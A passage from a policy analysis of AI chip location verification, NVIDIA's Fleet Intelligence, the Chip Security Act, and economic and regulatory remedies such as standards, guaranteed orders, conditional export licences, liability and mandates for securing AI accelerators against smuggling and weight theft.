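A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the formula for fibre allows any distance up to 2,900 kilometres, so the chip could be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but can't make a distant chip answer faster than physics allows. The method is therefore good at confirming that chips are close to where their owners say they are, but a slow reply is only grounds for suspicion.

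Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), citing CSET, a research group at Georgetown University. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond in fibre is enough to cause an error that large. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

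The scheme also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted it, as researchers extracted keys from Intel's processors, a cheap computer in Singapore could respond in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. It would be simpler to keep the chip offline. Its failure to respond would look suspicious, but an official would still have to find out whether the chip was stolen, broken or in a warehouse.

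Chinese developers can also rent chips that never leave their approved location and would therefore pass a location check. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of such rentals in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### What CSET found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) is the most thorough public assessment of these trade-offs. It compares methods by their accuracy and security, and by whether officials can verify the result and repeat the check. Pings and physical inspections came out best. The researchers judged pings more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections, or asking owners to mail in chips for examination.

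They concluded that a ping system was affordable, though at a "non-trivial cost", and cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. In a hypothetical case where landmarks and staff cost $10 million a year, the annual cost would be $100 per chip for 100,000 chips but only $10 per chip for a million. Inspection costs rise with the number of sites because inspectors have to visit each new one. A ping system still needs some inspectors to visit sites where chips have stopped responding or answered too slowly.

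CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Its finding therefore supports using the system as a cheap enforcement tool, but not the claim that the US could safely relax export controls because chips report their location.

The report recommends that regulators first let companies choose their own methods, then decide after a trial whether to require a particular one. It calls for one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent organisation certified by the Commerce Department run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

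### From the Chip Security Act to Fleet Intelligence

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. That month, lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, to make companies verify where exported AI chips are.

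NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, didn't accept that there was a problem to solve. He said that month that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

The proposal soon caused trouble for NVIDIA in China. In April 2025, the Trump administration banned sales there of the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to stay within the export limits, but reversed the ban a few months later, as Lawfare describes. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

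In August 2025, NVIDIA argued publicly against adding features that let outsiders check how chips are used. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It added that no secret backdoor could be a good one.

This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, because anyone who stole the right key could disable chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. It is a weaker argument against location checks, because openly signing a random number gives the landmark no power over the chip, and the method needn't be secret. But a foreign customer may not trust that a chip with one American monitoring feature has no others, particularly if the customer can't inspect the firmware.

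In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres and could show which country a chip was in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a company blog post in May 2026 presented the tool as a way for customers to see all their GPUs, monitor their health and verify their integrity, all of which benefit the owner.

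The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that month anyway. Under the terms quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from the day the bill became law to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, using techniques already feasible on that day. Location pings would qualify, but so would periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could move the evidence before a scheduled inspection.

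Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's views in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said the company's representatives had responded in technical discussions that "yeah, of course we can do this", meaning they could do what the bill required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

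Foster sponsors the bill and so has an incentive to call it practical. Still, his account is plausible, since NVIDIA was already selling chips that produce signed reports and offering free software that could show which country the chips were in. His account also doesn't directly contradict the industry association, because the bill allows ordinary inspections, which are feasible, while nobody had tested pings across a large fleet whose owners were trying to cheat.

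By then, US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer in Singapore, had helped smuggle NVIDIA's products to China. Megaspeed denied it.

On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricted China's ability to rent chips abroad (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

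Two weeks later, on 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the results are for Commerce Department audits.

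Senators from both parties were hostile when Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as technology to "detect and prevent chip smuggling" and says no company can stop smuggling alone.

As of 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on course to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A year earlier, NVIDIA had led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill, with White House support.

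### Did NVIDIA move because of its customers?

Customers' own needs probably explain why NVIDIA built Fleet Intelligence, or at least why some of them use it. An operator with thousands of GPUs in several countries wants to know which are overheating or missing. NVIDIA says the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a real market for monitoring, but those GPUs are a small share of the total, since CoreWeave alone has bought at least 250,000.

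Political pressure is a much better explanation for the requirement, which came two weeks after the new licensing rule and three days before the hearing. The requirement serves government audits and applies only outside the United States, although American owners have just as much reason to monitor their chips' health.

NVIDIA had to make the tool compulsory, but that is weaker evidence against commercial demand than it seems. Smugglers would never volunteer, so any tool for catching them has to cover everyone. Honest cloud companies might welcome a rule that cleared them of suspicion, but they would mostly gain easier access to chips that the US government controls.

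International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for customers it had already vetted. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval. This is a form of commercial demand, but it would disappear if the licence requirement were removed.

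NVIDIA can also put commercial pressure on its customers to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A cloud company may join because it values the partner status, even if it would prefer not to be monitored.

Without outside pressure, NVIDIA had little reason to track where its chips went. Caro argues that its business grew by selling to anyone without needing to know where the chips ended up. NVIDIA earns the full price on a chip's first sale even if the chip is then smuggled. It has less reason to overlook smuggling during a shortage, because other customers would buy the same chips and losing the smugglers' business should cost it little.

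NVIDIA's fear of losing foreign customers' trust is a better commercial reason for resisting tracking. In the year to January 2025, about $17 billion of its revenue, or 13%, came from China. The summons over the H20 showed that even a proposal in Congress could give Beijing a reason, or an excuse, to act against the company. China also wants its own chip makers to grow, so some of those sales were at risk whatever NVIDIA did about tracking.

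Distrust in China will cost NVIDIA fewer sales now that Washington is about to close most of that market for advanced chips, but distrust in Europe, the Gulf or South-East Asia could cost it more. A law that covers every American chip designer would at least stop AMD from winning those customers by offering untracked chips, though Chinese companies still could. Cloud customers outside the US are also starting to look at the details of this tracking. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) advises German readers on what data Fleet Intelligence collects and what tenants should clarify.

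Political pressure can outweigh this fear. Suppose NVIDIA sells $20 billion of chips a year in a region, and requiring tracking would drive away 5% of those sales, or $1 billion. Without a threat from Washington, NVIDIA would lose money by requiring it. But if refusing would create a 10% chance that Washington blocks all sales to the region, the expected loss from refusing is $2 billion, and NVIDIA would do better to require tracking. NVIDIA could then describe the decision as voluntary even though the demand came from the government.

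NVIDIA runs Fleet Intelligence itself and earns money from the customers it would have to report, which also affects how far anyone should rely on the results. CSET wants an independent operator in order to avoid this conflict of interest. According to McGuire, NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from NVIDIA's other customers. McGuire sees this as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide whether NVIDIA's own tool is good enough or whether to require independent checks as a condition of export.

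## What outside pressure could close the gap, and at what cost?

Because export officials control access to foreign markets, they can press chip makers to add security features. Standards bodies, public buyers, research funders, courts and lawmakers can apply pressure in other ways. Each remedy suits a particular market failure, and somebody has to pay for it.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Who pays first |
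|---|---|---|
| Standards and certification | Buyers can't see how secure a chip is | Chip makers and data-centre operators |
| Guaranteed orders | Nobody knows whether customers will want a feature | Taxpayers |
| Conditional export licences | Chip makers earn little by protecting outsiders | Makers of less secure chips |
| Public research | Competitors can use the results for free | Taxpayers |
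| Liability and insurance | Losses fall on outsiders | Whoever the law holds responsible |
| Mandates | The race for speed | All makers and their customers |

### Standards that buyers can check

Certification lets one expert test a chip on behalf of everyone who buys it. In the earlier example, protection was worth $1,000 more per chip than it cost, but false claims drove it off the market. A certificate available only to secure chips would bring protection back. If testing costs $20 million and the designer sells 100,000 chips, testing adds $200 to the cost of each chip and leaves $800 of the $1,000 gain. A start-up that sells 10,000 chips would pay $2,000 per chip for the same testing, twice the gain.

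AI data centres don't yet have a settled standard to certify against. IAPS proposed one that would start from current best practice and later add levels meant to stop foreign governments. Companies could use it to prove their security to investors, insurers and customers, and governments could refer to it in contracts and export rules. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models, and found that they weren't designed for such sites. For example, they give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save in case a training run crashes.

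Several groups are now trying to supply the missing standards. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) listed a framework from its own AI centre, a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 Task Force's draft. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication from the same month, still reported "a lack of established standards". The document is voluntary and mostly describes threats. It recommends roots of trust and confidential computing but sets no minimum level of protection for chips, so a buyer couldn't use it to tell a secure accelerator from a weak one.

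*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, calls for accelerators that can deny the host computer access to their memory, whatever software the host runs, encrypt the links between chips, and resist tampering wherever data are unencrypted. According to the Task Force, NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because it relies on a protected CPU to isolate its memory and check its code. The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It tells them to approach chip vendors before a chip's architecture is settled, because the features take years to develop.

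Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which may matter more than any certificate, because a chip designer has a better reason to build a feature if several of its largest customers ask for it. However, FAI notes that few vendors sell the key hardware, which limits these customers' leverage.

This level of security would also reduce developers' flexibility. Under the draft, developers would keep the most valuable weights in a sealed-off part of the network, inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. The Task Force concedes that training one model across distant sites may then be infeasible. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft already connects distant data centres for this purpose.

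The main objection to standards is that companies learn to satisfy the checklist. *COMMAND* (Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan, 2022), which proposes a different kind of rule, cites the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983, which set criteria for judging the security of commercial computers. Few vendors adopted it, and its international successor, the Common Criteria, still produces paperwork that probably diverts resources from security. A tester can easily confirm that a chip has a root of trust, but can't easily confirm that its keys are impossible to extract. Using a checklist from early 2025, testers could well have passed the Intel and AMD processors that researchers broke later that year with cheap equipment.

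A standard can also be published before the technology is ready. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for tying model weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

### Guaranteed orders

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set standard once someone makes it. In the earlier example, a designer didn't build a feature that might have been valuable because it would have cost $50 million and the designer expected to collect only $40 million from customers.

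Suppose a government promises to buy 10,000 chips with the feature and pay $2,000 extra for each. That adds $20 million, so the designer expects $60 million and goes ahead. Now suppose the design has only a 75% chance of passing the government's security test, and nobody will pay extra for a chip that fails. The designer then expects $45 million and declines again. The government would have to raise the premium to about $2,700 per chip for the designer to go ahead.

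If the government commits in advance to buying chips with a security feature, it pays only if the feature works, whereas a researcher keeps a grant either way. But officials have to write the test before anyone has built the product, and a badly written test lets an insecure chip pass. The best-known precedent is a $1.5 billion commitment by donors to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already done much of the work on those vaccines, so its success is better evidence that guaranteed orders expand production than that they lead to inventions.

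Britain is using the method for AI chips, though not mainly to make them secure. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised its commitment from £100 million to £150 million for "novel, high-performance inference chips", which run models rather than train them. The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer, and the first should be running in early 2028.

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might house the machine, sets security conditions for the building and its operator. The host must have two general security certificates and meet an enhanced government framework for access control, monitoring and incident response. The notice lists no security features for the chips, although the purchase contracts may. DSIT also accepts a credible plan to get the certificates by December 2028, so the first chips could run for most of a year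 before the site is certified.

DSIT could have required attestation or encrypted memory as a condition of the order, but that might have excluded some of the start-ups the order is meant to help. The order is also small. Anthropic spends about as much on computing and infrastructure every two days, so a request from Anthropic would probably influence a large chip maker more than the British government's order does.

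### Export access as a reward

The US government can offer chip makers access to export markets, which is worth much more to them than an order of that size. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to foreign markets if they built a specified set of security features. For example, it might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to stop refusing licences by default for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS expects these commitments to pay for research without public money.

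Suppose a designer earns $1 billion a year in a region and sees a 30% chance that the US government will block sales there next year. If the designer trusts a promise to keep the region open for secure chips, that promise is worth $300 million, which easily justifies spending $50 million on a security feature. But if the designer sees only a 10% chance that officials will keep their word, the promise is worth $30 million, and the designer won't build the feature.

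American export policy gives companies reason to doubt such promises. The US government reversed itself on NVIDIA's H20. It also announced sweeping new chip export rules in January 2025, then said in May that it was rescinding them.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* sets out a more detailed version as an amendment to those January rules. The rules let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 chips equivalent to NVIDIA's H100, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. The amendment would cut the limit to 200 in countries where smuggling is a concern, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. At the same price per chip, the certificate would let a chipmaker sell an extra $37.5 million a year to each customer there that wanted the full amount.

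To earn the certificate, a designer would have to show that officials could check a chip's location, or that the chip would slow down sharply if somebody moved it to a banned country or used it for a banned purpose. Either feature would also have to resist tampering or reveal it. Officials would approve each chip model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and could withdraw the certificate if somebody found a way around the feature.

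Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted strongly encrypted data from ordinary export restrictions. All the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets the rule's conditions. That is encouraging, but encryption was already a mature technology, while Burga expects some of the chip features to need years of research.

Burga's design tightens the rules for ordinary chips instead of loosening them for certified ones, so if the security feature fails, smugglers can get no more chips than they could before. CNAS's version could loosen existing controls, so a failure would do more damage. Burga would not use the certificate to allow sales to China or Russia, because a determined government could probably defeat the security feature.

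**A certified chip wouldn't necessarily protect its owner's model weights.** It could report its location correctly and still leave the weights in unencrypted memory. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, CNAS, 2024) argues that location reporting and weight protection depend on much of the same research, since both need chips that withstand a skilled attacker with physical access. Export officials who also want to prevent weight theft would still have to require that protection. They may struggle to judge whether chips provide it, since the responsible bureau is, according to Burga, "chronically underfunded and understaffed".

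### Research that competitors can use

A company has little reason to pay for security research that its competitors can copy. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, Ammann and Dalrymple propose public funding for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop the tamper-proof enclosure and checking processor that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and disable the chip. The team would publish the design so that outsiders could look for flaws and any chip maker could build a compatible version.

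The open design would cost $30 million, about 0.3% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three months, so the industry could easily afford it. But if six chip designers would each gain $10 million from the design, none would pay for it alone, even though it would be worth $60 million to the group.

Ammann and Dalrymple suggest two ways to run the programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund several competing teams. Alternatively, a focused research organisation, a non-profit set up to solve one technical problem, would keep a single team together and might move faster. IAPS wants DARPA to create two programme-manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. CNAS also lists DARPA as a funder. Britain announced an £18 million hardware security programme in June 2026.

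Public research may still fail to produce a product. The $30 million would pay for a prototype that works in a realistic setting. Chip makers would then have to adapt it to their own designs. CHERI's funders got working technology, but phone makers didn't adopt it. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make such mechanisms secure enough.

The programme could also come too late. If it started in 2027, it would finish in 2030, and Ammann and Dalrymple expect the data centres built in the next few years to hold most of the world's future AI hardware. They may be too pessimistic, because operators replace chips much sooner than buildings.

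Research on side channels, another of IAPS's priorities, could help sooner because some discoveries would lead to new firmware or better shielding for machines already in use.

### Making somebody pay for the harm

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that technology vendors don't bear the cost of underinvesting in security. Liability law can shift some of that cost to them, but how much depends on how much of the harm courts can make a company pay for. The table applies the first Gordon–Loeb formula to the earlier example, in which a theft costs the developer $1 billion and outsiders $9 billion.

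| What the developer has to pay for | Its best security budget | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own loss | $22 million | 3.2% |
| All outside harm, but courts trace one theft in ten | $34 million | 2.3% |
| Up to $2 billion of outside harm, then bankruptcy | $45 million | 1.8% |
| Half of the outside harm | $64 million | 1.3% |
| All of the outside harm | $90 million | 1.0% |

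Tracing is probably the biggest obstacle. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attacker used, that the attacker had a stolen copy, and that better security would have prevented the theft.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including parts sold separately, so an accelerator that NVIDIA sells in Europe almost certainly falls within it. A TPU that Google keeps in its own data centre and rents out probably doesn't, because Google never puts that chip on the market.

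Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products with security appropriate to the risks, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For NVIDIA, the maximum would be more than $3 billion, based on its revenue for the year to January 2025.

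The Act leaves manufacturers a lot of discretion. Makers of most products can assess their own compliance. Some processors with security functions face stricter procedures, but a GPU designed mainly for arithmetic probably counts as an ordinary product. Makers also base a product's protections on its intended and foreseeable uses. Intel and AMD could again argue that physical attacks are outside what their TEEs promise to stop, and regulators would have to decide whether it was foreseeable that customers would rely on TEEs to protect them from a dishonest operator.

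The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including chips and software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, only that a product was defective and caused their harm, and courts can treat poor cybersecurity as a defect. But only individuals can claim, and only for injuries, damage to private property, or the loss of private data. A leak of private information isn't enough by itself. A patient hurt because an attacker corrupted a hospital's AI system might have a case against the chip maker, but an AI developer couldn't claim for stolen weights.

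From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. This should increase demand for security in general, though developers may comply by using guards and network controls instead of secure chips.

**Insurance** could turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly bill. A developer with a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion theft would pay at least $100 million a year for full cover. If it spent $22 million on security, the same cover would cost about $32 million. The developer would save $46 million overall, provided the insurer could verify the security work.

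*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes how early policies dealt with this problem. Insurers refused to pay customers who had not taken reasonable steps to maintain their security, made customers bear the first part of any loss, and based premiums on the precautions they could observe. Many newer contracts require preventive measures and include help with reducing risk, according to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. Attestation could help insurers by proving which machines were running in protected mode.

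An insurer charges only for losses it might have to cover, so insurance does little for outsiders unless the law lets them claim compensation. With strong liability, compulsory insurance could prevent developers from escaping their debts through bankruptcy. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) argues for requiring service providers to buy it, especially those that aren't very averse to risk. In the table's bankruptcy example, a developer that had to insure against all the outside harm would have reason to spend $90 million on security instead of $45 million. But a flaw in a popular chip could lead to claims from many developers at once, so insurers might refuse to cover the worst cases.

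### A compulsory share of speed

A mandate can stop chip makers from competing by leaving security out. In the earlier example with two designers, a designer gained at most $3 billion by leaving protection out, so a larger fine would persuade both to include it.

Hastings and colleagues propose an "open mandate", which would require every maker to devote a fixed share of a product's resources to security. The share could be measured in speed, energy or design cost, and each maker would decide how to use it. A maker could then change its defences as attacks changed, without waiting for a regulator to update a list of required defences.

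To enforce a mandate on speed, the regulator has to know how much security slows each machine. Published averages are a poor guide. One memory defence slowed programs by 8% on average, but slowed one test program by 62% and others not at all. The COMMAND system would estimate the slowdown while the machine is in use:

1. The maker runs test programs with and without the defence, and records events inside the processor, such as delays in fetching data.
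2. It trains a small neural network to predict the slowdown from those events.
3. It installs the network, which takes up only 12 kilobytes, on every device it sells.
4. The device sends occasional reports to the regulator, which rewards the owner, perhaps with a tax credit.

Hastings and colleagues tested the method with two software defences on an ordinary processor. The average error was below one percentage point for both, but individual estimates were much less reliable. For the memory defence, 95% of them were within about 30 percentage points of the true slowdown. A regulator could therefore use the average of many estimates, but could not rely on just one.

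They also simulated attackers trying to steal from defenders, using a 39% average success rate from a survey of ransomware attacks. They varied six assumptions, such as how much an attacker could take and how well security spending worked. Without a mandate, defenders lost nothing to attackers in about 65% of the combinations. When every defender had to spend 10% of its assets on security, the share rose to about 73%.

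The simulation is weak evidence for a real mandate because it covers the full range of each assumption without estimating which values are likely. The improvement it found therefore doesn't predict how many attacks a mandate would stop. In the combinations where defenders were already safe, the mandate cost them 10% of their assets and had no benefit. Hastings and colleagues think a mandate would help in the real world, because attackers plainly do succeed.

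A 10% loss of speed would cost $250 million a year on the $2.5 billion fleet in the earlier example. If a theft would cost society $10 billion, the mandate would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is possible, but under the Gordon–Loeb formula a well-chosen $90 million security budget would cut the chance by nine points.

The bigger problem is that an open mandate measures how much speed a maker gives up, not how much protection its customers get. The same protection on NVIDIA's B200 slowed text generation by 4% with efficient software, but by far more with inefficient software. Under a 10% mandate, the maker with efficient software would have to give up more speed, while the other would already comply. Hastings and colleagues assume that makers will act in good faith and leave the problem of cheating for later work. They also want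 device owners to join voluntarily, so the owners who value speed most could decline the tax credit.

A mandate also has to apply to the right companies. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (2022) simulated a network of connected organisations and found that compulsory security spending could produce better results than letting them choose how much to spend. Strict rules for households and companies with few connections had no notable effect, but requiring more spending from only the best-connected organisations quickly became very expensive. For AI chips, this suggests starting with chip designers, large cloud companies and leading developers, and leaving out small owners, such as a hospital with eight accelerators.

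### How intervention could make things worse

Rules can lock chip makers into a design that soon stops meeting customers' needs. If a regulator in 2015 had required every TEE to include an integrity tree, Intel couldn't later have dropped the tree to support the much larger protected memory that cloud customers wanted. Officials can avoid this by judging each design separately, as Burga suggests, but chip makers then have to invest years ahead without knowing which designs officials will accept.

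Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. In early 2026, apparently only NVIDIA's products would have met a requirement for confidential computing on the accelerator itself. AMD, Google and Amazon would have had to redesign their chips, and start-ups would have had to pay for certification before they had many sales to spread the cost over. Customers would have had better protection but fewer suppliers, in a market where they already have little bargaining power.

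A government may also use a security rule to weaken security. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret method designed by the National Security Agency. The government kept a copy of every chip's key so that police with legal permission could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, showed that users could block this access. The chip used a code only 16 bits long to check the data that gave police access, so a computer could find false data that passed the check in about 65,000 tries on average. Few people bought the chip, and the government soon abandoned it.

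CNAS cites the Clipper chip as an example of what not to build, and says that good mechanisms don't need secret monitoring or back doors. Publishing the design and letting outsiders attack it would make it harder to hide a weakness. But buyers abroad might still fear that the American government will demand a back door later.

A security mandate on American chips could make the world's chips less secure on average if it leads customers to buy less secure foreign chips. Suppose American chips have a 5% yearly chance of a serious breach, the mandate cuts it to 2%, and foreign chips have a 10% chance. If 20% of customers switch to foreign chips, the average is 3.6%, which is still an improvement. If more than 37.5% switch, the average is higher than before the mandate.

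Allied governments could limit this by adopting the same rules. CNAS notes that only a few countries, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, are important to the supply chain for the most advanced chips. If they agreed, buyers would have fewer good alternatives, but the rules wouldn't bind Chinese chip makers.
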